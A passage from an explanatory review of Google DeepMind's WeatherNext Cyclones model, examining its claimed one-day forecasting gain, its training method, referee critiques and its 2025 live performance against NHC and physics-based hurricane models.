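|---|---|---|---|
| Track, at 300 km | About 22 hours (ENS) | 27 hours | About 12 years |
| Intensity, at 15 knots | About 31 hours (HWRF) | 40 hours | About 13 years |

These figures come to slightly more than "a decade." The track result also agrees with the long-standing rule of thumb that track forecasts improve by about one day per decade. Earlier research cited in the supplement found this improvement in official forecasts from the NHC and from agencies in the western North Pacific. At that rate, a gain of 27 hours would take about 11 years.

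The researchers compared the improvements in hours of lead time, which made their claim more modest than a comparison in kilometres would have. ENS reduced its track error by 65 km over the decade, and WeatherNext reduced it by a further 100 km, which is equivalent to about 15 years of progress at that rate. The two measures give different results because errors grew by about 89 km per day of lead time in the comparison between WeatherNext and ENS, but by about 71 km per day in the comparison between the two ENS periods. Each kilometre of WeatherNext's improvement therefore equalled less extra lead time.

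All of this progress is cumulative. WeatherNext starts from ECMWF's analyses, so its 27 hours come on top of the improvements that helped ENS.

The evidence that WeatherNext's gain equals a decade of progress is weaker for intensity, mainly because HMON and HAFS have superseded HWRF. If the best current model were one knot more accurate than HWRF at this range, WeatherNext's gain would fall from 40 hours to about 30. The physics-based models' progress over the decade would also be greater than 31 hours, so WeatherNext's gain would equal less than ten years of progress.

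It is uncertain whether the newer models are that much better, since HWRF was still among the best for Atlantic intensity from 2023 to 2025. The 40 hours may therefore be close to the gain over the best physics-based models in the Atlantic, but may be too high in the East Pacific, where HAFS was mostly better than HWRF.

Another problem is that WeatherNext's 40 hours come from comparing an ensemble mean with a single forecast, while HWRF's progress over the decade came from replacing one single forecast with another. Some of the 40 hours would probably disappear in a comparison of single forecasts. The track calculation avoids this problem because it used ensemble means for both ENS and WeatherNext.

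HWRF is a demanding standard in one respect, though, because the researchers compared WeatherNext with a decade of unusually fast progress. Official forecasts of hurricane intensity in the Atlantic hardly improved between 1970 and 2010. Around 2010, the United States began the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, which invested heavily in HWRF, and official errors fell substantially over the next ten years. At the pace of 1970 to 2010, a gain of 40 hours would have taken far longer than 13 years.

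Each calculation uses a single, fairly high error level. WeatherNext's average track error at three days was only around 100 km, so an average error of 300 km occurs only in much longer forecasts. The gain at 100 km, which matters more once a storm is approaching land, could be larger or smaller than 27 hours. The supplement also has no historical comparison for wind size, so the numbers support the abstract's claim of a decade's progress only for track and intensity.

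The evidence for a decade of progress in track forecasting is good. For intensity, a decade is plausible, but comparing against a different, equally reasonable model could change the estimate by several years.

### A day of accuracy and a day of warning

Google DeepMind's announcement describes the gain as an extra day's worth of accuracy and also says it can give "an extra day of warning". *Tropical cyclones could be predicted with an extra day's warning* (2026), a commentary in Nature, also describes the gain as warning time in its title. Alet and colleagues measured only the gain in accuracy, by comparing forecast errors. They did not examine when agencies issued warnings or when people acted on them.

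Under the present rules, the NHC would still give 36 hours' notice of tropical-storm winds, not 60, even with a better model. But the warning would be based on a more accurate forecast, so it might cover a shorter stretch of coast and leave fewer people to prepare for a storm that misses them.

An agency could use the improvement to make its warnings more accurate or to issue them earlier. In the first invented example, suppose the agency normally warns people two days ahead, when the rival model's track error is 110 km. With the AI model, it could still warn them two days ahead but with an error of 80 km, or it could accept the 110 km error and warn them 14 hours sooner. It could also choose something in between, but it could not have both benefits in full. The better choice depends on how long people need to prepare and how much harm false alarms do.

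Some people would benefit without any change to the rules. A hospital that needs three days to move its patients has to decide well before an official warning. If a three-day forecast is now as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be, the hospital still decides at the same time but is less likely to move patients unnecessarily or leave them in danger.

A more accurate forecast may lead people who act on probabilities to act later. For example, boatyards might start preparing when the risk of a hit exceeds 5%. Five days ahead, a vague forecast might give every harbour along a coast a 6% risk, while a sharper one gives a few harbours 20% and the rest 1%. Every yard would start work that day with the vague forecast, but most would wait with the sharper one, and many would never need to act. The sharper forecast would be an improvement, even though the average yard would have less time between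 deciding to act and the storm.

Forecasters also had better guidance than ENS alone before WeatherNext. They combine several models and add their own judgement, so a day gained over ENS isn't a day gained over the official forecast. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports the NHC's findings that, in the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's live model "slightly outperformed" the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead and was about as skilful as the official forecasts for intensity. This comparison probably understates the model's contribution, because NHC forecasters could already use its predictions in their own forecasts. Even so, a slight advantage over the official track forecast is unlikely to amount to an extra day at those lead times.

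## Where the advantage was largest and smallest

Alet and colleagues mapped how WeatherNext's errors compared with those of ENS and HAFS along the paths that storms took in 2023 and 2024. Forecasters in Mumbai or Manila need this regional detail because an average gain of about a day could come from similar gains in every ocean, or from large gains in some places and none in others.

### How the error maps work

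Each point on a map marks a storm's observed position at one time. Several forecasts, begun on different days, predicted the storm's position and strength at that time. The researchers compared the two models' errors for every starting time from which both forecast the storm, then averaged the differences, so each point combines short and long forecasts.

The invented track errors used earlier to explain lead-time gain illustrate the effect. Here they all describe one point on a storm's path, with one forecast begun each day:

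| Forecast begun | Rival's track error | AI model's track error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | 60 km | 40 km | 20 km |
| 2 days before | 110 km | 80 km | 30 km |
| 3 days before | 180 km | 130 km | 50 km |
| 4 days before | 280 km | 200 km | 80 km |
| 5 days before | 400 km | 300 km | 100 km |
| Average | 206 km | 150 km | 56 km |

The map would show an advantage of 56 km at this point, with almost two-thirds of it coming from the two longest forecasts. On the storm's second day, it would show an advantage of 20 km, because these forecasts need an existing storm to start from and only the one-day forecast would exist. The advantage in kilometres can therefore grow along a storm's path even if the AI model is equally good at every stage of the storm's life.

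To cover as much of the ocean as possible, the maps include disturbances that have not yet become cyclones and storms that have turned extratropical. The main test excluded both, so the maps are not simply a breakdown of its results by location.

### What the maps show

WeatherNext's gains over ENS in both track and intensity were "mostly uniform" across basins and individual storms, and it did much worse in only a few places. The track comparison with HAFS was similar, but HAFS had the smaller error more often on intensity. Alet and colleagues found no clear link between WeatherNext's advantage and the ocean basin or the distance to land.

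In the main article, Alet and colleagues call the intensity results against HAFS "consistent across ocean basins and observed cyclones". Their description in the supplement, "more nuanced", is better. WeatherNext's average intensity error at three days was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a useful lead but not a large one compared with how much errors vary between forecasts. If, for example, the difference between the two models' errors had a standard deviation of 10 knots, HAFS would still be more accurate about 35% of the time.

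The lack of a pattern near land is a little surprising, because WeatherNext's 28 km grid blurs coastlines and mountains, which affect how quickly a storm weakens. HAFS might be expected to do better there. However, the supplement shows the results on maps and does not give average errors by basin or distance from the coast. A difference of one or two knots between basins would be hard to spot among hundreds of coloured points. The lack of a pattern also means that a storm's location is little help to forecasters in deciding when to trust HAFS over WeatherNext.

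### Storms that change direction

One referee noted that, in the first draft's maps, WeatherNext's track forecasts seemed to improve most on those of HAFS and ENS where storms changed direction sharply, for example when a westward-moving storm turned towards the pole. The referee suggested mentioning this in the paper.

The observation is plausible because a small error in the timing of a turn can cause a large track error. Suppose a storm moving west at 20 km/h turns north without changing speed. If a forecast has the storm turning 12 hours late, it will put the storm 240 km too far west and 240 km too far south, an error of about 340 km. If the predicted turn is six hours late, the error will be about 170 km. A model that forecasts the surrounding winds better should predict the timing of the turn more accurately.

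But the pattern could also appear without any special skill at forecasting turns. In this example, the better model halves the error, reducing it by 170 km. Halving a 100 km error for a storm moving in a straight line would reduce it by only 50 km, so the turn would stand out on the map even though the percentage improvement was the same. Storms also tend to turn towards the pole fairly late in their lives, when the average at each point includes more forecasts made further ahead.

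In their reply, Alet and colleagues addressed the referee's related question about whether the advantage depended on a storm's strength, but not the observation about turns. The published supplement does not mention the pattern either. Comparing percentage improvements for turning and straight-moving storms at the same lead time would show whether WeatherNext is especially good at forecasting turns. Until someone makes this comparison, the referee's observation is a reasonable hypothesis.

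### Why the significance test resamples storms

The first draft also suggested that a model with an advantage early in a storm tended to keep it throughout. If so, forecasters could compare two models' early errors and favour the better one for the rest of the storm. A referee could not see this pattern in the maps, and the authors removed the claim because they had not tested it.

Successive forecasts of one storm often share the same mistakes, even if early errors are a poor guide for forecasters. A significance test that treated these forecasts as independent would therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

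In this invented example, an AI model and a competing model each make 20 forecasts per storm for five storms. For simplicity, the difference between their errors is the same in every forecast of a given storm.

| Storm | Forecasts | AI model's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 knots |
| B | 20 | 6 knots |
| C | 20 | 5 knots |
| D | 20 | −4 knots |
| E | 20 | −5 knots |
| Average | | 2 knots |

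A bootstrap test checks how much this average depends on which storms happened to occur. It draws five storms at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates a new average. Drawing A, A, C, D and E gives an advantage of 2.4 knots, while B, D, D, E and E gives a disadvantage of 2.4 knots. In 1,000 such draws, the AI model would do worse about 220 times, so its lead could easily be due to luck. Drawing 100 individual forecasts instead of five storms would almost never reverse the result, which would make the same evidence look conclusive.

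Alet and colleagues resampled whole storms 1,000 times for their matched comparisons. They called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

This was the right choice, but resampling the storms cannot show how the models would compare in a very different year. All the storms came from two or three seasons, and storms in the same season share some of the same large-scale weather.

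The researchers used another method for the strike-probability tests, because a false alarm has no real storm to resample. They treated the scores as a time series and allowed for the similarity between scores close together in time.

### Which lead times pass the test

Alet and colleagues report that "almost all" the improvements are statistically significant, and charts in the supplement mark the lead times at which they are. They report that the improvement over HAFS in forecasting intensity was significant from half a day to three and a quarter days ahead.

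WeatherNext's average intensity error was lower than that of HAFS at every lead time, but the evidence outside this range is too weak to rule out chance. This limit is important because the NHC forecasts intensity up to five days ahead.

WeatherNext had no significant lead in the first few hours because interpolation makes both models' forecasts start from almost the same wind speed. In the version the researchers applied to WeatherNext, the adjustment shrinks steadily to zero over 48 hours, so the models' own forecasts have more influence as time goes on.

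At longer lead times, the likely problem is that too few storms last long enough. With so few storms, a real advantage of two or three knots could fail the test. The advantage itself may also shrink.

WeatherNext's advantage over ENS in forecasting cyclone tracks was large in longer forecasts. At five days, WeatherNext's average error was 230 km and that of ENS was 370 km. ENS had an error of 230 km at about 3.75 days, so WeatherNext was about 30 hours ahead. Its lead in general weather forecasts also grew with forecast length, from 16 hours at one day to 30 hours at seven days.

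According to the article, WeatherNext's wind probabilities had significantly more economic value than those of ENS at all lead times, wind thresholds and cost-loss ratios. The supplement's narrower claim, which refers to "many" lead times, is safer.

### How far the results apply to every ocean

The researchers took the HAFS forecasts from NHC files that contain only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, so the description of WeatherNext's intensity advantage over HAFS as "consistent across ocean basins" applies only to those two basins.

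Because the forecasts are matched, the same limit applies to the article's main comparison with ENS and GenCast. That comparison becomes global only after day five, when the HAFS forecasts end, so the five-day track errors of 230 km and 370 km come from the same two basins. For shorter forecasts of typhoons and Indian Ocean cyclones, the worldwide strike-probability tests and the maps comparing WeatherNext with ENS are better evidence.

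The quality of the storm records is another limit. Aircraft often measure the winds inside Atlantic hurricanes that threaten land, but agencies in most other basins estimate them mainly from satellite images. The study's US estimates come from the NHC for its own area and from the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, a US military agency, for most of the rest of the world.

These estimates share one definition of wind speed, but their accuracy varies by region. A referee asked the authors to discuss how using the US figures affected data quality outside US waters. In response, they explained in the paper why they had chosen those figures, which answers only part of the request.

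As with wind radii, consistent errors in these estimates could favour WeatherNext, which trained on them. The researchers could have checked for this by also scoring forecasts against the converted winds from other countries' agencies, but they used those only for training.

Gaps in the records also create a problem for storm size. During training, if all four radii for a wind speed were missing, the researchers set them to zero. This is correct for a storm too weak to have winds of that speed, but for a strong storm whose radii nobody recorded, it would train the model to predict that those winds were absent. If these gaps were more common in some basins, the model could underestimate storm size there.

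### Atlantic data and the Indian Ocean

A referee raised the related concern that the model might learn relationships from the North Atlantic, where good data are plentiful, that do not hold for storms in the North or South Indian Ocean. Applying them there could cause systematic errors.

Alet and colleagues agreed that differences in data quality could introduce biases. They replied that the model trains on storms from all basins at once, and that the weather analyses are of uniform quality worldwide. They also considered the 2023 and 2024 storm records good enough for testing in every basin. Their main argument was that WeatherNext improved on its rivals consistently across basins, which suggested that it generalised well.

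The model's design offers some further reassurance because its inputs include latitude, longitude and a land-sea map, so it can learn that similar weather patterns lead to different storms in different oceans. Atlantic storms also don't dominate the training data by number, since the western North Pacific produces more cyclones than any other basin. However, the location inputs could also help the model copy the habits of the agency that keeps the records in each region.

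The consistent gains over ENS are good evidence that the problem is not severe, at least for track, where ENS is a strong baseline and storm positions are fairly reliable. They are less convincing for intensity, because ENS usually makes storms too weak, so WeatherNext could carry over a bias from the Atlantic and still beat it easily. The North Indian Ocean has only about five named storms in a typical year, so two seasons provide very little evidence. A much stronger test would measure average errors and biases in each basin against local agencies' winds as well as the US estimates.

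## Why coarse data was enough to forecast intensity

The strongest winds in a hurricane may blow in a ring only 40 km across. The 2 km nest in HAFS has about 20 cells across such a ring, while the whole ring can fit inside a block of four cells on WeatherNext's 28 km grid. Yet WeatherNext had the smaller average intensity error. Google DeepMind says this surprised scientists and that fully explaining it is still an open research question.

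The company also describes the model's data as "100x coarser than traditional models", without saying which models it means or whether it is comparing lengths or areas. The ratio depends on both:

| Model and grid spacing | WeatherNext's cells are longer by | WeatherNext's cells are larger in area by |
|---|---|---|
| HAFS nest, 2 km | 14 times | 196 times |
| HWRF inner nest, 1.5 km | 19 times | 348 times |
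| ENS, 9 km | 3 times | 10 times |

Measured by area, the "100x" figure is too low for the hurricane models, though roughly the right order of magnitude, and ten times too high for ENS.

### What a coarse map contains

A 28 km map cannot show a storm's core, but it shows most of the conditions that strengthen or weaken the storm. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) explains that intensity depends mainly on how much energy the ocean can supply and on how air temperature changes with height. Wind shear, a change in wind between low and high levels, can weaken a storm by letting in dry air. WeatherNext takes in sea surface temperature, along with wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere. These conditions often vary over hundreds of kilometres, so a coarse grid can represent them well. However, the model has no data on heat below the sea surface, which matters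 when a storm stirs up colder water.

Forecasters were already using coarse data to predict intensity. In 1994, Mark DeMaria, later a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and John Kaplan published the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), which estimates a storm's future strength from its recent behaviour and averages of the weather around it, without simulating the core. According to Gomez and colleagues, forecasters still use such schemes because they are skilful, particularly at longer lead times. This makes WeatherNext's accuracy less surprising, despite its coarser grid. The advance is that a neural network finds the useful patterns itself, in full weather maps, well enough to beat the high-resolution models.

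### Turning storm records into maps

The network works with grids, but a best track is a table of positions, wind speeds and sizes. Alet and colleagues therefore converted each storm's record into maps on the same grid as the weather data.

One map marks each storm with a bell-shaped patch with a scale of 120 km. Its value is 1 at the storm's centre and falls smoothly towards 0. A forecast patch that is slightly off still overlaps the correct one, and the error grows with the distance between them. If the map marked only the cell containing the centre, the network would have to find one cell among about a million, and missing by one cell would count as much as missing by thousands of kilometres.

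The other maps hold the storm's properties. The copy of the model on Hugging Face has 15 of these: maximum wind, central pressure, the radius of maximum wind and the twelve wind radii. In the training data, they have values only near a storm's centre. Training ignores the blank areas, so the network learns how strong and large a storm would be if its centre were at a given point.

In the earlier example of a cell with a narrow band of 120-knot winds, the weather map should show the cell's average of 94 knots, but the storm map can show 120. The network can therefore output the right number without a finer grid, as long as the surrounding weather contains enough clues.

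According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers chose 120 km because it covers several grid cells but is small enough to keep storms separate, since no two storms in the record were within 240 km of each other. A referee thought this choice was central to the results and asked for a test of other values. The researchers replied that retraining would take too many resources, so it is unclear how much the accuracy depends on the choice of distance.

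### Training one network on weather and storms

At each of about a million grid points, the network takes in 83 weather values from each of two successive analyses, plus fixed information such as the land-sea map. It passes all this to a mesh of 40,962 points spread over the globe, does most of its calculations there, and converts the result back to the 28 km grid. The mesh is even coarser than the grid, since each mesh point covers about 12,500 square kilometres on average. But each point holds 768 numbers, which can describe much more than the average weather in its area.

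The researchers added storm records late in training. The first 500,000 of about 575,000 steps used only weather data, on a one-degree grid with cells about 111 km wide. The researchers then switched to a 28 km grid. They spent 5,000 steps training only the part of the network that produces the storm maps, then trained the whole network on weather and storms together. They combined the two kinds of data because the storm archive has fewer than 5,000 storms, while the weather data totals nearly 20 terabytes. A network that has already learned how the atmosphere behaves should need fewer examples to learn about cyclones.

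The training also discourages the blurred compromises that make many AI forecasts too weak. For each example, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the training compares them with the observed value, y, using the fair version of the CRPS:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 80 or 120 knots. A network that always forecasts 100 gets a score of 20, where lower is better. One that picks 80 or 120 at random for each forecast has the same average error, 20 knots, but two of its forecasts differ by 20 knots on average, which reduces its score to 10. The network therefore does best by producing realistic storms of both strengths. If the training used squared error instead, a forecast of 100 knots would score best.

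### How the members differ

Each ensemble member receives 32 random numbers at every six-hour step, which adjust the strength of signals throughout the network. The same 32 numbers apply to the whole globe. Alet and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on FGN that sharing the numbers encourages changes that fit together across the map. Adding separate random noise at each point could instead produce a patchy map unlike any real atmosphere.

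The members also come from four separately trained networks, which started from different random values and can give different answers where the training data are inconclusive. Each member uses one of these networks for its whole forecast. The authors told a referee that they had informally tried more than four networks and found no significant gain, but they did not publish a comparison.

A tracking program then turns the maps back into a storm's path, wind speed and size. It starts from the storm's known position, looks for a nearby patch on the next location map, and interpolates between grid cells to get the storm's properties at the centre of that patch. The first live version instead took a weighted average over the patch, which blurred the wind radii because they depend on the exact position of the centre. That is why the software change in September 2025 improved the radii so much.

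### Which part of the method improved intensity

Alet and colleagues tested two parts of the method separately on 2023 storms, using forecasts they had not adjusted to the latest storm reports.

| Change | Effect on track | Effect on intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Add storm records to the training | Slight gain, significant only from 5.25 to 7 days | Negligible |
| Read the storm from the network's storm maps | Small gain at short lead times | Consistent gain |

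The first test compared WeatherNext Cyclones with FGN, which learned only from weather data. A conventional tracking program located the storms in both models' weather maps and estimated their winds from central pressure. The intensity error was nearly the same for both models, which suggests that the storm records had not taught WeatherNext Cyclones to produce more realistic storms on its weather maps. Its general weather forecasts were not noticeably better either.

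The second test used the same trained network and changed only how the researchers extracted the storm. Reading intensity directly from the storm maps reduced the intensity error. Using the maps also slightly improved track forecasts at short lead times, because the conventional program can place a storm only at a grid point. A centre at a random position in a 28 km cell is on average about 11 km from the middle, which matters when the total track error is still small.

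The intensity gain therefore came from predicting the recorded wind directly. The authors made a stronger claim in their replies to reviewers, calling joint training "critical" and saying that it "substantially reduces intensity error" compared with a separate tracking program. That is a fair description of direct wind prediction and joint training combined, but it doesn't show that one network has to learn weather and storms jointly. Elsewhere in the replies, they said more cautiously that joint training "slightly improves" track forecasts.

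A better test would be to train a network on weather, leave it unchanged, and then train only a storm output on top of it. The researchers did this for 5,000 steps during their own training. Scoring the model at that point would have been close to this test, but they published no such result.

The best available evidence comes from AIFS-TC, the separate correction that roughly matched Google's live model on average intensity error in 2025. It was trained on only nine years of storms, and an AI coding agent built it in a few hours under one scientist's direction (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, *AIFS-TC*, 2026).

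AIFS-TC and Google's WeatherNext each have an advantage in this comparison. AIFS-TC takes in the storm's current strength, which WeatherNext's network does not, and this probably helps it at short lead times. WeatherNext benefits from an ensemble mean, while AIFS-TC corrects a single forecast. AIFS-TC doesn't predict wind radii, so joint training might still help with storm size, but it is evidently not essential for average intensity. The Nature study's other argument for joint training, that one model is simpler to maintain than two, is more convincing.

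The AIFS-TC results also suggest that a 28 km weather forecast contains much of the information needed to estimate intensity, even when the winds it predicts are far too low. Rapid intensification remains difficult to forecast. In those cases, Google's model was too low by 23 knots on average, AIFS-TC by 19.5 knots, and the NHC's official forecasts by 19.7 knots. The NHC's forecasters also had the high-resolution models, so access to finer grids had not solved the problem.

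### An even coarser version

WeatherNext Cyclones Mini is a stronger test of how much detail the model needs. Each of its 111 km cells can contain a hurricane's entire core and covers some 3,000 times the area of a cell in the HAFS nest. Mini was less accurate than the full model, but Alet and colleagues found that it mostly had smaller errors than earlier models for intensity, wind size and track. Google has released both versions, so other researchers can check the results.

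Comparing Mini with the full model doesn't show how much accuracy the 28 km grid adds, because Mini also has a smaller network and uses one network instead of four. The scoring also helped Mini, because the researchers adjusted its forecasts to each storm's observed strength, as they did for the full model, so its estimates of current wind speed didn't rely on a 111 km map alone. That adjustment fades over 48 hours, so the results beyond two days are more impressive.

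### Inferring a storm's strength without simulating it

One referee argued that the first draft made the model sound more like a physical simulation than it was. Every six hours of the forecast, the model passes only its predicted weather map to the next step and discards the storm's properties. The referee therefore described the system as a global weather model with an added tool for estimating cyclone strength and size.

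If the weather map shows a hurricane with 80-knot winds while the storm output correctly gives 130, the next step starts from the map and doesn't use the storm output. In HAFS, the stronger winds would be part of the simulation and affect how the storm and its surroundings developed. HWRF also simulates the ocean, so a powerful hurricane can cool the water beneath it and lose some of its energy supply.

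The authors agreed that the storm output does not influence the weather during a forecast. They changed "resolve" and "simulate" to "infer", removed a sentence about fine-scale core dynamics, and no longer claimed to have "overcome" the challenge of forecasting cyclones. But they defended the design, arguing that live storm reports differ from the reviewed best tracks used in training, so a network that relied on a storm's previous strength might perform worse in real use. They also maintained that joint training creates a "meaningful coupling" between weather and storms. The slight track improvement after five days supports this, but the coupling happens only during training.

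The referee's distinction matters little to someone who only needs an accurate maximum wind, but it matters more to a scientist studying why a storm strengthened, because WeatherNext cannot show what happened in the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye. A model that infers strength from past storms could also be less accurate for a storm unlike any in its training data. Physics-based models have weaknesses in unusual storms too, and the study did not test which kind of model forecasts them better.

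### The physics in the starting data

WeatherNext depends on ECMWF's physics-based model for both its training data and the analysis that starts each forecast. The longer archive used a 2016 version of that model, while the more recent analyses came from newer versions. ECMWF's current model has a 9 km grid, so the 28 km analyses that start WeatherNext's forecasts are simplified versions of more detailed ones and probably retain some effects of the finer detail.

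The study therefore compares methods of forecasting from an analysis, not complete systems that turn observations into forecasts. The comparison with ENS is fairly clean because ENS also starts from ECMWF's analysis. The comparison with HAFS is less clean because HAFS takes its surrounding weather from the American global model, so some of WeatherNext's lead could come from better starting data. Running WeatherNext from an American analysis would help show how much.

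The minute of computing for a WeatherNext forecast doesn't include collecting observations or turning them into an analysis. An agency could use WeatherNext in place of its own forecasting model, but someone would still have to produce the analysis. A referee pointed to FuXi Weather, an AI system that also processes observations. The authors cited it but did not compare its cyclone forecasts with WeatherNext's.

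## Live forecasts and outside checks in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, Google DeepMind began publishing WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts on a public website, Weather Lab. Live forecasts are a stricter test than past storms because nobody knows the outcome when the model runs, and late data or faulty software can make the results worse. A team at the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) had evaluated the model before the season. According to Google DeepMind, the team found that it forecast track and intensity at least as well as the best models in use. The team's leader, Kate Musgrave, later co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so this evaluation was not an outside check.

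### The version forecasters saw

The neural network stayed the same throughout the 2025 tests, but on 25 September Google replaced the tracking program that turns its maps into a storm's path, strength and size. The new program reads a storm's properties at its exact centre and has an extra step to prevent sudden jumps in the track. Alet and colleagues scored the 2025 season three times to measure the effect:

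| Version scored | Tracking program |
|---|---|
| Original | Old program all season |
| Version described in the paper | New program all season |
| Real-time version | Old program until 25 September, then the new one |

The new program noticeably improved intensity forecasts and greatly improved wind radius forecasts. Forecasters had only the real-time version, so for more than three months the intensity and wind radius forecasts they used were less accurate than the paper's main results suggest. The Atlantic season was unusually late, with about 70% of its activity after 10 September, which limited the effect on forecasts there.

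### Track forecasts in 2025

The fullest record of the model's first season is the NHC's annual verification. Cangialosi and colleagues compared its ensemble mean with other models and with the NHC's own official forecasts, using matched cases. Two of the report's four authors also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, but they used the NHC's long-standing rules. These are the average track errors, converted from nautical miles to kilometres:

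| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | Google's model | NHC official | ECMWF single forecast | HAFS, version A | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 49 | 58 | 70 | 84 | 85 |
| Atlantic, 2 days | 135 | 77 | 91 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 190 | 198 | 238 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 78 | 207 | 211 | 234 | 269 | 410 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 323 | 334 | 671 |
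| East Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 65 | 61 | 56 |
| East Pacific, 2 days | 116 | 72 | 76 | 100 | 106 | 101 |
| East Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 84 | 97 | 131 | 158 | 145 |
| East Pacific, 4 days | 66 | 105 | 144 | 185 | 221 | 220 |
| East Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 162 | 207 | 252 | 302 | 295 |

The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the East Pacific, which formed before the model was available.

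The live results at three days support the study's claim that the model gains about a day. In the Atlantic, its three-day error was about the same as ECMWF's error at just over two days, a gain of roughly 23 hours. The equivalent gain in the East Pacific was about 38 hours. At five days in the Atlantic, however, the gain over ECMWF was less than an hour. That five-day sample is small and comes from only a few storms, so the model may still have an advantage at that range, but the result shows how much one season can differ from the average. The table also leaves out the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, which was the study's main comparison for track forecasts and is usually more accurate than the single forecast at longer lead times.

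The choice of rival model matters even more in a widely reported comparison by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. Using preliminary data for 13 Atlantic storms, he found an average five-day track error of 165 nautical miles (306 km) for Google's model and 360 nautical miles (667 km) for the American global model, GFS, according to TechSpot (2025). The NHC's final figures are almost the same. However, GFS had an exceptionally poor season at five days, and ECMWF's error was only 2 km larger than Google's. McNoldy's result is therefore correct, but it reflects GFS's performance in 2025 more than that of physics-based models in general.

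The NHC found that Google's model "slightly outperformed" its official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead, although the model's error at three days was 18% smaller. The wording probably reflects the NHC's usual measure, skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple statistical forecast. The statistical forecast was off by 544 km on average, and the official forecast had a skill of 72%, compared with 77% for Google's model.

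The model's three-day track forecasts were about 9 hours ahead of the official ones in the Atlantic and 15 hours ahead in the East Pacific. Its lead over the forecasts people received was therefore well short of its one-day lead over individual physics-based models.

### Intensity forecasts in 2025

The results for intensity were less one-sided. These are the average errors in knots, for almost the same numbers of forecasts as in the track table:

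| Basin and lead time | Google's model | NHC official | HAFS, version A | HAFS, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Atlantic, 2 days | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 17.3 | 17.2 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| East Pacific, 1 day | 8.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
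| East Pacific, 2 days | 11.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| East Pacific, 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| East Pacific, 4 days | 15.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| East Pacific, 5 days | 16.7 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 15.7 |

In the Atlantic, Google's model beat both versions of HAFS for the first four days and was about level with the official forecasts. In the East Pacific, one or both versions of HAFS did better from two and a half days onward. At five days, version A's error was almost 5 knots smaller than Google's. Human forecasters beat Google's model there at every lead time.

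Earlier reports had been more favourable. In August, James Franklin, a former head of the NHC's forecasters, found that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts of Hurricane Erin for the first three days, according to WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). By early November, the model ranked first for both measures in both basins in Franklin's preliminary figures, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Franklin, now at CIRA, is another co-author of the *Nature* paper. The NHC's final figures confirm the track result for most lead times, but not the intensity result for longer East Pacific forecasts.

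The old tracking program may explain part of the weaker intensity performance, since the NHC's figures appear to come from the forecasts as Google issued them. The results also fit the *Nature* study reasonably well. WeatherNext's intensity advantage over HAFS in that study was statistically significant only up to three and a quarter days, and 49 forecasts of a few East Pacific storms are too few to contradict a two-year average. Forecasters still needed to consider HAFS in 2025.

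### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa, one of three Category 5 Atlantic hurricanes in 2025, struck Jamaica on 28 October. Its path was hard to predict because the winds steering it were weak, so a small error in the predicted winds could send a forecast in the wrong direction. Model forecasts differed widely, and forecasters were unsure how quickly the storm would strengthen.

The NHC issued its first advisory on Melissa on 21 October. On 24 October, four days before landfall and while Melissa was still a tropical storm, it predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica. NOAA puts the track error of that forecast at 11 nautical miles, or about 20 km. The NHC's average four-day error in the Atlantic that season was 205 km, so such a close forecast must have involved some luck. But its other forecasts for the storm were good too, with an average five-day official error about half the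 2020–2024 average.

Google's model had the best track forecasts of Hurricane Melissa. NOAA describes them as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecasts, and considerably better than those of the other individual models. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC make a historic forecast by predicting the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica.

The track results make that plausible. Forecasters had the model's output, which was more accurate than most other guidance, and their own forecast was close to it in accuracy. However, they also had aircraft observations, other models and their own experience, and there is no way to know what they would have predicted without the AI model. The evidence that it contributed to the intensity forecast is weaker, because neither NOAA's track comparison nor Google's announcement gives the model's wind errors for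 Melissa.

### Adding the model to a consensus

NHC forecasters rarely rely on one model, so they need to know how much a new model improves their consensus, the forecast they make by combining several models. A model that is less accurate than the consensus can still improve it if it makes different mistakes.

The study's first draft included a test of this kind. In the review file of Alet and colleagues, a referee summarizing the draft listed benefits to the operational consensus among the reported improvements. But the supplement gives no figures for the resulting reductions in track or intensity error.

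For two unbiased intensity forecasts, the expected benefit depends on three things: the typical error of the existing consensus (a), the typical error of the new model (b), and the correlation between their errors (r). If the new model gets a weight of w, then:

combined error² = (1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

The errors here are root-mean-square averages. The formula also works for track errors on a flat map if r measures how closely their directions and sizes agree. Three invented cases show what happens when both forecasts get equal weight:

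| Existing consensus | New model | Correlation | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
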